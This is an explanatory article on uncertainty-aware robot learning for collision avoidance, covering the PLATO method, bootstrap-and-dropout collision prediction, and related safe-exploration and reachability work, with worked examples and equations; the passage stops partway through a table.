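# Pieter Abbeel's work on uncertainty-aware robot learning for collision avoidance

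## The problem of crashes during training

Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, co-developed two methods that let a robot learn to avoid obstacles with less damage during training. In the first, PLATO (*Policy Learning using Adaptive Trajectory Optimization*), a planner flies a drone while a neural network learns from the planner's choices. Kahn, Zhang, Levine and Abbeel posted it in March 2016 and presented it at ICRA, a robotics conference, in 2017. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, by Gregory Kahn, Adam Villaflor, Vitchyr Pong, Abbeel and Sergey Levine, followed in February 2017. It describes a robot that predicts collisions from camera images and slows down when the prediction is uncertain.

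Abbeel's work on collision avoidance addresses a difficulty in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a score and adjusts itself to score better next time. A robot learns what an action does by carrying it out, so it has to collide to learn which actions cause collisions. Crashes do no damage in a video game, but a drone that hits a wall at speed may be unable to fly again and continue learning.

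Crashes are more likely in new surroundings, because a neural network is fitted to the situations in its training data and its output may not be sensible elsewhere. A partly trained drone that has practised in one corridor may steer straight into a wall when it turns into another. The robot is therefore most at risk where it has the least experience and the most to learn. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a review of the field, treats safety as a requirement during learning as well as for the finished controller. Kahn's later dissertation, *Mobile Robot Learning*, lists safety during learning as one of three main obstacles to robots that learn in the real world, along with the shortage of data and the difficulty of telling the robot what to do.

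For years researchers relied on improvised safeguards. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) lists some of them, including a trained pilot ready to take over a helicopter by remote control, an empty test track for a sliding car, and a net around an acrobatic quadrotor (a drone with four rotors). These work for a demonstration, but handing control to a pilot is itself a notorious source of accidents. Training in simulation first reduces real flight time, but small differences between the simulator and the world can still cause a neural network to make errors.

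### A drone and a pillar

A drone flying across a room towards a pillar has a *state*, $x$, which is its true position, speed and orientation. Its *observation*, $o$, is its sensor data, perhaps a small grey image in which the pillar appears as a dark stripe. The drone has to estimate the pillar's distance from this image. An *action*, $u$, is a command such as "forward at one metre per second". The *policy* is the rule, here usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. A *rollout* is one run from a starting point to a crash or a time limit.

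A model of the *dynamics* predicts the next state from the present state and action, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$. For a quadrotor, textbook physics supplies a decent approximation, and both Berkeley methods take one for granted. The hard part is the pillar. Kahn and colleagues make this explicit in their *cost function*, the score that the robot tries to keep low:

$$C(x_t, u_t, M) = C_{\text{task}}(x_t, u_t) + \mathbb{1}_{\text{coll}}(x_t, M)\, C_{\text{coll}}(x_t)$$

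The first term penalises the drone for straying from its task, which might be to fly forward at a set speed. The indicator $\mathbb{1}_{\text{coll}}$ equals 1 if the drone is in collision and 0 otherwise, and $C_{\text{coll}}$ is the penalty for a collision, which can be higher for a fast impact than for a gentle one. Only the collision indicator depends on $M$, the layout of the room.

Given such a cost, *model-predictive control* (MPC) is a standard way to fly the drone. The drone searches for the short sequence of actions with the lowest total predicted cost, carries out the first action, checks its new position, and plans again. Frequent replanning corrects for gusts and small errors in the dynamics. If the planner has a map of the room, it can check directly whether a path runs through the pillar, but with only a camera it has to estimate the probability.

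Such an estimate can be uncertain for two reasons. Suppose the drone has tried to fly past the pillar a thousand times in a draughty room and hit it three hundred times. A 30% forecast for the next attempt is a good one, and another thousand attempts won't lower it, because the draught is random. If the same drone then meets a glass door for the first time, the network may output a 2% chance of collision, but it has no relevant experience to base that figure on. This second kind of uncertainty is called *model uncertainty*, or epistemic uncertainty, and more data can remove it.

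Kahn and colleagues argue that when a network is trained to output a variance along with its prediction, the variance captures the noise in the training data. Training does not ensure that the variance is high for images unlike any in that data, and those images matter most for safety.

### Earlier answers to the dilemma

Abbeel had worked on the problem before. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) started from the observation that most exploration algorithms of the time implicitly assumed ergodicity, meaning that the robot can eventually get from any state to any other and so can recover from any mistake. This assumption is usually false for physical machines, since a robot such as a helicopter cannot recover from a crash.

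Their remedy was to let the robot explore only where it could probably get back. An exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if, whenever someone recalls the robot, some return policy brings it home with probability at least $\delta$. The robot must use the same return policy for every world it considers possible. If the way back runs either left or right and the robot cannot tell which, knowing that a way back exists is not enough.

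Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore computed a lower bound on the probability of return and kept that bound above $\delta$. This rules out some safe routes but preserves the guarantee. They tested the method on a simulated rover crossing two square kilometres of real Martian terrain, where it could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. They scored exploration by the drop in entropy of the rover's height map, which measures how much uncertainty about the terrain it removed. An explorer with no safety constraint scored 3,214 because it soon got stuck in a crater and could learn nothing more. The safe explorer scored 7,680 at $\delta = 0.98$ and 35,975 at $\delta = 0.70$.

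The method requires a finite list of states, knowledge of the robot's current state, and a probabilistic belief about where each action leads. The belief must also be informative about places the rover has not visited, which was possible in the Mars simulation because the rover could measure heights from a distance. At $\delta = 0.98$, planning each step took about six seconds, enough time for a drone flying at two metres per second to travel twelve metres. Fisac and colleagues admired the analysis and drew on it, but thought the grid worlds were too simple to capture how speed and momentum contribute to real accidents. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) offered similar guarantees with less computation, but still required a finite list of states and needed a starting set already known to be safe.

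Control theorists had an answer that deals with momentum directly. In reachability analysis one begins with the states that count as failures and works backwards. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, describe the calculation as a game between the controller, which steers away from failure, and a disturbance such as wind, which pushes towards it. Let $g(x)$ be the distance from the drone to the pillar's surface, negative inside it, and let $G(t,x)$ be the distance at the end of the game, at time 0, if both sides play as well as they can from state $x$ at an earlier time $t$. Then $G$ solves

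$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial t} + \max_{a}\min_{b}\ \nabla G \cdot f(x,a,b) = 0, \qquad G(0,x) = g(x),$$

where $a$ is the control and $b$ the disturbance. Wherever $G$ is negative, the worst wind can force a crash whatever the drone does. A variant of the calculation covers a crash at any moment up to the end. Speed matters a great deal. A drone that can brake at 3 metres per second squared needs 1.5 metres to stop from 3 metres per second and 6 metres to stop from twice that speed, so, if it cannot swerve, the danger zone in front of the pillar grows fourfold.

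The solution also supplies the evasive action, so it is well suited to guarding a robot as it learns. The learning algorithm controls the robot freely inside the safe region, and the guard takes over at the edge. Gillula and Tomlin (2012), in *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, used such a guard while a real quadrotor learned to hold its altitude, and the learned controller outperformed the one they had tuned by hand. In the experiment by Fisac and colleagues, posted three months after the Berkeley uncertainty paper, a quadrotor learned to follow a vertical path close to the ground without crashing. When the experimenters switched on a fan that the model did not account for, the system detected that its predictions no longer fit and backed away.

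No other early method has better evidence of safe learning on real hardware. But the obstacle in the Fisac experiment was the floor, and the drone had access to its height above it. The guarantee also holds only if the disturbance stays within the assumed limits. Wider limits make that more likely but shrink the region in which the robot may learn. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, because it traditionally runs on a grid over all of them. With a hundred points per variable, the grid has ten thousand points for two variables and $10^{20}$ for ten. In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) write that analyses that update as the robot learns had been limited to about two dimensions. They reached ten for a simulated quadrotor near hover, partly by splitting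 the problem into smaller ones.

A camera makes the problem harder, because even a 16 by 16 pixel image contains 256 numbers, and nobody can write down equations for how they change as the drone moves. Kahn and colleagues rejected reachability methods because of both the sensor input and the high dimension.

The objection about images has since weakened somewhat. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) runs the analysis inside a world model, a network that compresses images into a short code and predicts how the code will change. But world models can also fail on unfamiliar input. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a world model with no data on robots entering a failure region predicted that the robot would jump out of the region to safety. *Measuring the Conservatism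 of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) also notes that a certificate for the compressed code does not automatically apply to the real robot.

Another line of work set aside the physics and trained a network to warn of likely errors. *Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) describes a drone that flew through dense forest, using a single forward camera to build a depth map and choose a path. A second network took the raw video and scored, from 0 to 1, how likely the depth map was to cause a planning error. The researchers trained it on 50,000 images, using depth from a stereo camera as the ground truth. When the score rose above 0.5, the drone stopped following its plan and moved sideways or up and down for three seconds, without rotating, until the picture improved. At 1.5 metres per second, it flew an average of more than a kilometre between interventions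 by the safety pilot.

Kahn and colleagues raise two objections to this design. First, an alarm trained on examples has no sound basis for classifying a scene unlike all of them, and may classify it as safe. Second, somebody has to design the emergency manoeuvre. The second objection is plainly right, since Daftry and colleagues say they built their manoeuvres by hand for a few known kinds of failure. The evidence for the first is mixed. Their alarm did go off over open ground, which it had not seen in training, but this was one of a few hand-picked illustrations, and nothing in the method makes the alarm respond reliably to unfamiliar scenes.

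The closest forerunner of the 2017 paper came from MIT. Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy (2015), in *Bayesian Learning for Safe High-Speed Navigation in Unknown Environments*, wanted a radio-controlled car to take blind corners fast. A conventionally safe planner always keeps enough visible free space to stop in, so it crawls round every corner. Yet in most buildings the corridor simply continues. Their car learned the probability of a collision from four measured features of each planned action, among them its speed and its clearance from known obstacles. For an action with features $\phi$, the estimate is

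$$P(\text{collision}) = \frac{\alpha(\phi) + \sum_i k(\phi,\phi_i)\,y_i}{\alpha(\phi)+\beta(\phi)+\sum_i k(\phi,\phi_i)}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if training example $i$ led to a collision and 0 if not, and the weight $k$ is large for examples that resemble the present case. The terms $\alpha$ and $\beta$ together act as five imaginary examples, added in advance, that encode the old stopping-distance rule. In familiar surroundings, the car typically had a hundred or more relevant examples, so the imaginary ones made up less than 5% of the total weight. Where nothing in the data resembled the scene, they made up nearly all of it, and the car drove like the conventional planner.

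The car, trained only on corridor data, attempted 25 simulated maps that mixed corridor and forest. It got through all of them with the built-in fallback rule and 12% without it, because without the rule or any forest data, the planner accelerated to full speed among the trees. In simulated corridors like those it had trained on, the car drove about 80% faster than the conventional planner and still did not crash.

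Richter and colleagues had already built a robot that became cautious in situations unlike those it had trained on. But their car used a laser range finder, which measures distances directly, and they chose the four features by hand, a limitation they acknowledge. Those features determine which examples count as "similar", and the stopping-distance rule also depends on them. Their training data came from a simulator in which a second planner, with access to the full map, worked out which actions would lead to a crash, so the car didn't have to try those actions itself.

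### Two different things to rely on

The two Berkeley methods are both meant for neural networks that work from raw sensor input, but they differ in the information available to the robot during training. PLATO assumes that the true state is available during training but not afterwards, for example from motion-capture cameras. An MPC planner with that information acts as the *teacher* and does all the flying, while the *learner*, a network that receives only the drone's own observations, trains to imitate a planner. PLATO does not estimate uncertainty. It avoids crashes because the half-trained network never controls the drone, but it can train only where the teacher has access to the true state and the position of the obstacles.

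The 2017 method drops that requirement and trains the robot in a place it has no map of, though the drone still needs to know its own motion well enough to follow velocity commands. The robot's *collision predictor*, a network that estimates the probability of a crash from an observation and a planned sequence of actions, has to learn from the robot's own collisions. The method uses an estimate of model uncertainty to keep those collisions gentle. Kahn and colleagues warn that the robot may crash at full speed if this estimate is too optimistic, and that it never learns to go fast if the estimate is too pessimistic.

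## PLATO: a planner that flies while the network learns

PLATO grew out of guided policy search, a family of methods in which an optimal-control algorithm finds good behaviour and a neural network learns to reproduce it. The algorithm computes a simple controller for each of a handful of starting states. Each controller steers the robot back towards a planned path in proportion to how far it has strayed, and has to keep a cost function low while staying close to what the network would currently do. The network trains on the resulting runs, the algorithm adapts the controllers to the updated network, and the cycle repeats. In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015), which Abbeel co-wrote, the controllers used the robot's full state while the network received only its observations. The process converges on a solution in which the controllers and the network visit the same states.

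Such controllers are risky on a drone because they are computed from a model of its dynamics, and a small error in the model can cause a crash before the next round of planning. Zhang, Kahn and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Control Policies for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles with MPC-Guided Policy Search*, instead used MPC to fly the drone, replanning from its actual position at every step. In one test, they gave two rotors of a simulated quadrotor an 8% speed error that its model did not include. The quadrotor never crashed in training with MPC, but with the precomputed controllers it crashed in 46 of 360 flights around a cylinder and 76 of 120 down a hallway.

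This version needed the drone to return to the same starting states. The planner had to stay close to the network's behaviour several steps ahead, but it could not predict the laser readings the network would receive at future positions. Zhang and colleagues therefore fitted a linear approximation of the network's behaviour to the previous batch of flights. The approximation is good only near those flights, so every batch had to begin from the same 18 positions in front of the cylinder, or the same 6 in the hallway. Kahn, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *PLATO* that this is awkward for a robot learning to move through a crowd, since everyone in the crowd would have to repeat the same path in each episode.

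### Why copying a good pilot is not enough

Training the network on recordings of MPC flying as well as it can would be simpler, but the recordings would leave out situations that the network's own errors lead to. Suppose the planner always passes a pillar at a distance of one metre, so every recorded image shows the pillar at about that distance. If a small error by the network lets the drone drift to half a metre, the image is unlike any in the training data. The network's next action is then less reliable, and the drone drifts further.

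Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a network that errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations the expert visits can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ errors over $T$ steps when it is in control. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, that is up to 100 errors, one at every step, compared with one in total if errors did not compound.

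More flights by the same pilot may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a controller to steer a video-game kart around a track floating in space, using small images as input. Extra laps by a human expert did not make the kart fall off less often, because the laps were nearly alike and showed little about how to recover from mistakes.

Their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), lets the learner drive. The expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. After 15 rounds, the kart never fell off the track. In earlier rounds, partly trained policies drove, and the game put the kart back on the track whenever it fell. The expert can keep control for a fraction $\beta_i$ of the time in round $i$, but the guarantee holds only if the average of $\beta_i$ falls towards zero.

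*Imitation Learning by Coaching*, by He, Daumé and Eisner, changes the labels instead. A coach recommends actions that do reasonably well on the task and that the learner already rates highly, and its recommendations move towards the expert's choices as training goes on. The learner's own policy still collects the data. They tested coaching on choosing which features to acquire for a classifier, where a bad choice does no physical damage.

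Later theory has complicated the case against plain imitation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) derives an error bound that does not grow with the number of steps, for a deterministic expert and a learner trained with logarithmic loss. The bound assumes that the learner can reproduce the expert, which a network with only a camera often cannot do when the expert has the full state. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, found that when commands are continuous, as rotor speeds are, the error of a smooth deterministic imitator trained only on recorded demonstrations can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in some stable systems. They also proved that plain imitation works if the expert's data are spread widely enough, which lends some support to the idea of moving the teacher off its best path.

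### The training loop

PLATO does this without giving the learner control. At each time step $t$:

1. The teacher, an MPC planner with access to the true state $x_t$, solves
$$\pi_\lambda \leftarrow \arg\min_{\pi}\; J_t(\pi \mid x_t) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(u \mid x_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(u \mid o_t)\big).$$
2. The drone carries out an action drawn from $\pi_\lambda$.
3. A second planner solves the same problem from the same state without the KL term. Its action, $u^*$, is the training label.
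4. The pair $(o_t, u^*)$ goes into the dataset.

Here $J_t$ is the expected cost from time $t$ onward, and $\pi_\theta$ is the learner, which outputs a distribution over actions given the observation $o_t$. The KL divergence measures how much the teacher's distribution differs from the learner's, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on that difference. After each round of flight, the learner trains on the whole dataset, and the next round starts with the updated network.

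The KL term covers only the current step, for which the drone already has an observation. The planner therefore doesn't have to predict future sensor readings, and the drone can keep flying without resets.

To see how the teacher trades the two terms off, suppose the drone is approaching a pillar and $u$ is its sideways speed in metres per second. The planner's best action is 1. The half-trained learner would fly straight on, at 0. Let the planner's cost be $a(u-1)^2/2$, where $a$ is large if departing from the best action is expensive. If both distributions have a variance of 1, the KL divergence is $u^2/2$, and the teacher minimises

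$$\frac{a}{2}(u-1)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}u^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad u = \frac{a}{a+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $a = 1$, the drone in open space moves sideways at 0.5, halfway between the two proposals. Near the pillar, where $a = 20$, it moves at 0.95, and the learner's proposal has little effect. The switch needs no alarm or threshold, because $a$ is larger where a mistake would be worse. If the teacher can also choose its own variance, the best value is $\lambda/(a+\lambda)$, so its actions also become less random near the pillar.

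The label is 1 in both cases. After a few steps at half the proper sideways speed, the drone is somewhere the planner alone would not have taken it, and the dataset records the best way to continue from there. Training on these labels penalizes the learner's errors more where the second planner's distribution is narrow, which means that the exact action matters there.

At $\lambda = 0$ the method is plain imitation. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, it approaches the version of DAgger that hands over all control after the first round. After training, the network flies on its own, without solving an optimisation problem at every step. The survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists solving time as a significant limitation of MPC in many real applications, and so a common reason to replace it with a trained network.

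### The cost bound

Kahn and colleagues prove that the final policy satisfies

$$J(\pi_\theta) \le J(\pi^*) + \delta\sqrt{\epsilon}\;O(T) + O(1),$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps, $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy, and the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1. The constant $\delta$ limits the damage from a single action by the learner, if the optimal policy takes over straight afterwards. The constant $\epsilon$ limits the KL divergence between the learner and the label planner in the training data.

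The proof starts with the optimal policy in control for all $T$ steps and hands the steps to the learner one at a time. Each handover adds at most $\delta$ times the probability that the learner acts differently, and that probability is at most $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ in the states the teacher visited. The learner will visit somewhat different states. If the KL divergence between teacher and learner never exceeds $\epsilon'$, their state distributions at step $t$ differ by at most $2t\sqrt{\epsilon'}$. Summing over all steps, Kahn and colleagues get an extra cost of

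$$\delta T\sqrt{\epsilon} + \delta T(T+1)\sqrt{\epsilon}\sqrt{\epsilon'}.$$

Choosing $\lambda$ large enough for $\epsilon'$ to shrink as $1/T^2$ keeps the whole expression linear in $T$. DAgger has the same rate, but its learner has to act during training.

The theorem gives only limited support for safe flying. It bounds the cost of the finished policy, not how often the drone crashes while learning. The bound is also useful only if $\delta$ is small, meaning that the optimal policy can recover quickly from a mistake. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that $\delta$ can grow in proportion to $T$, in which case the bound is no better than the one for plain imitation. This may apply near obstacles, since a drone might not recover quickly from a wrong action just in front of a wall.

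The choice of $\lambda$ also involves a conflict, because the proof requires the teacher to stay very close to the learner, while the drone is safe only if the teacher can overrule the learner. Suppose $\epsilon'$ must be at most $1/T^2$, or 0.0001 for a flight of 100 steps. In the pillar example, the executed action must then lie within about 0.014 of the learner's. Near the pillar, this requires a $\lambda$ of roughly 1,400, and the drone flies almost straight at the pillar. The conflict eases as the learner improves, because staying close to the learner then pulls the teacher less far from the right action. One could therefore raise $\lambda$ during training, but Kahn and colleagues describe no such schedule. They chose $\lambda$ by increasing it from zero until the teacher's cost began to rise. This is a sensible way to protect the drone, but it does not ensure that the theorem's condition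 holds.

The last step of the proof has a gap as well. The term for the difference in states should contain the largest disagreement between learner and planner over all states, which could be 1. Kahn and colleagues replace it with $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, a bound they assume only for states in the training data. Without that substitution, the second term is $\delta T(T+1)\sqrt{\epsilon'}$, and with their choice of $\epsilon'$ it grows in proportion to $\delta T$ no matter how well the learner fits its data. Making $\epsilon'$ shrink as $1/T^4$ would fix the rate but require an even larger $\lambda$.

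With continuous actions, two independent draws almost never match exactly, so "acting differently" has to mean that the action distributions overlap poorly. The overlap depends on how noisy they are. If the two average commands differ by 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.005 when both standard deviations are 1, and 50 when both are 0.01. Simchowitz and colleagues show that guarantees of this type are impossible for deterministic policies with continuous actions. PLATO's policies are random, so this result does not apply to them, but the bound is weak if the noise is small.

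### Flights through canyons and forests

The main evidence for PLATO therefore comes from experiments, all of them in simulation. Kahn and colleagues flew a quadrotor at a target speed of 6 metres per second through a winding canyon with turns of up to 45 degrees every half metre. They also flew it at 2 metres per second through a forest of cylindrical trees, each a metre across and spaced 2.5 metres apart on average. The learner received the drone's orientation and velocities, plus either 30 laser distances covering the half-circle ahead or a grey camera image of 5 by 20 pixels. Its small network had two hidden layers of 40 units and set the motor speeds directly.

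They trained each method ten times with different random seeds. After each iteration, which took two minutes of flight, they tested every policy on 20 flights and measured the average time to a crash. DAgger and coaching are sensitive to how quickly the expert gives up control, so they tried each with four schedules. In three, the expert's share of control fell steadily to zero by the last iteration, halfway through training or a quarter of the way through. In the fourth, it dropped to zero after the first iteration.

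PLATO learned faster than the alternatives, and its final policies flew at least as long. Some DAgger schedules eventually reached similar flight times, but with many more crashes during training. PLATO averaged less than one training crash per iteration, about the same as plain imitation, in which MPC flies without the KL term, so the KL penalty reduced safety very little.

But the MPC planner was not perfectly safe. Kahn and colleagues added random noise to the controls and observations, and the planner's cost function penalises closeness to obstacles but does not forbid collisions. Even one crash every ten minutes would be expensive on a real drone.

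The most informative test switched the drone between canyon and forest during training. A policy trained only in the canyon cannot fly among trees, so the methods that let the learned policy control the drone crashed many times after the switch. PLATO still averaged less than one crash per episode, because its planner departed from the learned policy's actions when they became dangerous. A schedule fixed in advance can do this only if someone knows when the surroundings will change.

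Kahn and colleagues also built a version of the forest with fixed-length flights and exact resets so that they could compare PLATO with the earlier MPC-guided policy search. PLATO's policy flew substantially longer before crashing than the earlier method's. A network given perfect state information and a local obstacle map did much worse than one trained on raw observations, apparently because the mapping from map to action was harder to learn. PLATO worked with a fairly broad range of $\lambda$ values.

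Kahn and colleagues left real drones to future work, and there the teacher's inputs, the true state and the obstacle positions, would be harder to get than in a simulator. They defend the switching test as realistic by describing a quadrotor that explores a building where one floor is painted a different colour, but PLATO could train there only if someone had mapped each floor first.

A teacher with the full state can also produce labels that the learner cannot reproduce, such as a swerve away from a pillar outside the camera's view. PLATO's label planner does not account for this. In *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024) measured how much this can matter, using a simulated quadrotor with a forward camera among four pillars. Their teachers, which were given the distance to every pillar, succeeded in more than 98% of flights. Learners trained with DAgger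 succeeded in 8%, and those trained by plain imitation in 5%.

Messikommer and colleagues then added a penalty for differences between the teacher's and the learner's actions at any point in the flight, and trained the teacher's network directly to reduce them. The teacher learned to point the camera where the drone was going, and the learner's success rate rose to 46%. The system reached 38% without the penalty, so much of the gain came from its other parts. Each figure is an average of only three training runs. PLATO's planner has no comparable incentive to reduce later differences, because its KL term covers only the present action.

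### When adapting the weight helps

*When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (Haklidir, 2026) used simulated motorway driving to test whether an uncertainty estimate could automatically set the weight on a privileged teacher's guidance. The teacher had the full state, while the learner had noisy observations that omitted each nearby car 10%, 25% or 50% of the time.

Here the weight $\lambda$ multiplies the learner's penalty for departing from the teacher's advice, so a large value means strong guidance, whereas in PLATO a large value keeps the teacher's actions closer to the learner's. The learner also drives on every other step during training, so the study tests how well it learns, but not PLATO's protection against crashes. Haklidir trained several networks to predict the next observation and raised $\lambda$ when their predictions disagreed. The table gives the average score, where higher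 is better.

| Guidance | 10% missing | 25% missing | 50% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 136.6 | 81.9 | 75.2 |
| Fixed, λ = 0.01 | 138.2 | 121.7 | 96.2 |
| Fixed, λ = 0.1 | 114.2 | 117.0 | 105.6 |
| Adaptive | 138.8 | 126.6 | 89.2 |
| Steady decrease | – | – | 116.5 |

The adaptive weight did best with 10% or 25% of the cars missing, but each of those two scores comes from a single training run. Its lead over the small fixed weight was negligible in the easiest condition and modest in the middle one. In the hardest condition, where every method had three runs, it did worse than both fixed weights. A schedule that steadily lowered $\lambda$, with no estimate of uncertainty, did best there. Its worst run scored 103.3, against 72.5 for the adaptive method.

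The adaptive weight had dropped to its minimum within about the first 3,000 of 50,000 training steps. A missing car appeared as zeros both in the networks' input and in the observation they had to predict, so their predictions agreed even though none of the networks had any data on that car. Haklidir calls this "observability blindness" and suggests training the networks to predict the full state, which is available during training, but has not yet tested the change.

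## Collision prediction that slows the robot when it is unsure

In the method Kahn and colleagues posted in February 2017, the robot learns from its own flights to estimate the risk of a crash from its camera images. It does this without the map or the teacher that PLATO relies on.

### One decision

Suppose the drone is flying towards the pillar with a target speed of 1.6 metres per second. Its camera produces a 16-by-16-pixel greyscale image. The planner has a fixed list of 190 candidate action sequences, each a straight line at constant speed, that vary in direction and speed. On the real drone, each sequence lasted three half-second steps, so a candidate covered 2.4 metres at the target speed and 0.6 metres at 0.4 metres per second.

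The collision predictor takes the image and one candidate sequence and computes a number, $f$. The logistic function $L$ turns this number into a probability:

$$P = L(f) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}.$$

An $f$ of 0 means a 50% chance of a crash during the sequence, $-3$ means about 5%, and $3$ means about 95%. The network is small, with two hidden layers of 40 units each. The planner runs it on every candidate action sequence, adds the expected crash penalty to the penalty for straying from the task, and picks the sequence with the lowest total. As usual in MPC, the drone carries out only the first action before planning again.

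After each batch of rollouts, Kahn and colleagues cut the recordings into pieces as long as one candidate sequence. A piece gets the label 1 if it contains a collision and 0 if it does not, so nobody has to label images by hand. They then retrain the predictor on all the pieces collected so far and use the updated version for the next batch.

Because the predictor takes actions as part of its input, the same image can yield a high collision probability for flying straight and a low one for veering left. But the drone only observes the outcomes of the actions it carries out, so the predictor has to generalise to the other candidates. Even in a familiar room, its input can therefore differ from the training data, for instance when it evaluates a fast approach after training on only slow ones.

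### How the networks come to disagree

A single network outputs one $f$ per candidate but does not indicate how much data supports it. Kahn and colleagues therefore train several networks and measure how much their outputs differ.

They build a bootstrap ensemble by training each network on its own dataset, starting from its own random weights. They make each dataset by drawing examples at random from the original, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new dataset is the same size. Some examples appear several times, and about 37% do not appear at all. The networks' outputs agree where data are plentiful, because the networks have all trained on similar examples. Where data are scarce, the outputs spread out because they depend on each network's starting weights and on which examples it happened to get.

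The starting weights may matter more than the resampling. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured the two contributions separately in image and text classifiers. For a classifier trained on 50,000 photographs, the contribution from resampling was on average 11% as large as the contribution from randomness in training, which includes the starting weights. For one trained on 900 medical images, the figure was 66%. A robot with a few minutes of experience also has a small dataset, so resampling could matter more for it than for a large image classifier.

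Kahn and colleagues, however, resample short pieces of rollouts rather than whole ones. If the pieces overlap, one crash in their simulation can appear in as many as six of them, and the chance that a resampled dataset misses all six is about 0.25%. Nearly every network would then have trained on every crash, and most of the disagreement between networks would have to come from their starting weights.

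Dropout produces a spread of predictions from a single network. During training, it switches off a random selection of units on each pass, which prevents the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on, running the same input through the network many times, and taking the mean and standard deviation of the outputs. They proved that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that includes a measure of uncertainty.

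One of their tests used about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the end of the data, a network with dropout turned off confidently predicted a value that made no sense. Leaving dropout on did not improve the average prediction, but the predictions varied enough to signal that it might be wrong. Their spread increased with distance from the data when the network used rectified linear units, whose output can grow without limit, but stayed bounded with tanh units, whose output levels off. The collision predictor uses rectified linear units, which are the better choice here.

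Kahn and colleagues combined bootstrapping and dropout because each has a weakness. A bootstrap ensemble needs many networks, and each extra network means another 190 evaluations before the drone can move. They used 50 networks in simulation but only 5 on the real robots. If the outputs follow a bell curve, a standard deviation computed from 5 of them is typically wrong by about a third, compared with a tenth for 50. Dropout provides more outputs without training more networks, but it tends to underestimate the uncertainty. So they ran every network several times, each time with different units switched off, and pooled the results. The dropout rate was 20% in simulation and 5% on the real robots.

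### The cautious estimate

The planner does not use the average prediction directly. It first raises it in proportion to the spread:

$$\tilde P = L\!\left(\mathbb{E}[f] + \lambda_{\text{STD}}\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}[f]}\right).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[f]$ is the mean of the pooled outputs, $\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}[f]}$ is their standard deviation, and $\lambda_{\text{STD}}$ sets how cautious the robot should be. Suppose the mean is $-3$ and $\lambda_{\text{STD}}$ is 1. If the standard deviation is 0.5, then $\tilde P = L(-2.5)$, or about 0.08. If it is 3, then $\tilde P = L(0) = 0.5$, so the planner treats a crash as having a 50% chance even though the networks' mean output is the same.

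The formula multiplies the odds of a crash by $e^{\lambda_{\text{STD}}\times\text{spread}}$. When $\lambda_{\text{STD}}=1$, this factor is about 1.6 for a spread of 0.5 and about 20 for a spread of 3.

Kahn and colleagues compute the spread before applying $L$ because the logistic curve is almost flat at both ends. If two networks output $-10$ and $-4$, their mean is $-7$ and their spread is 3, which is a large disagreement. As probabilities, however, the outputs are 0.00005 and 0.018, which both look safe. With $\lambda_{\text{STD}} = 2$, adding twice the spread of the probabilities to their mean gives 0.027. Adding twice the spread of the raw outputs to their mean and then applying $L$ gives $L(-1)$, or 0.27, which is ten times as high. Computing the spread after applying $L$ would therefore hide disagreement in scenes that the networks on average classify as safe, where a drone flies fastest.

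Gal and Ghahramani had shown a similar effect with a network that recognises handwritten digits. They rotated an image of a 1 in steps and ran each version through the network 100 times with dropout on. Partway through the rotation, the network classified the image as a 5. The raw scores for different digits overlapped so much that this classification was unreliable, even though the final probability from a single pass could be close to 1.

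### From uncertainty to speed

The penalty for a crash grows with the square of the robot's speed, $v$:

$$C_{\text{coll}} = \lambda_{\text{COLL}}\,v^2, \qquad C \approx C_{\text{task}} + \tilde P\,\lambda_{\text{COLL}}\,v^2.$$

The square is a natural choice, since the energy of an impact grows in the same way. To see the effect, take a simplified task cost of $(v-1.6)^2$, set $\lambda_{\text{COLL}}$ to 10, and hold $\tilde P$ fixed. The total is lowest at

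$$v = \frac{1.6}{1+10\tilde P}.$$

The table gives the result for a mean output of $-3$.

| $\lambda_{\text{STD}}$ | $\tilde P$, spread 0.5 | Best speed (m/s) | $\tilde P$, spread 3 | Best speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 1.09 | 0.05 | 1.09 |
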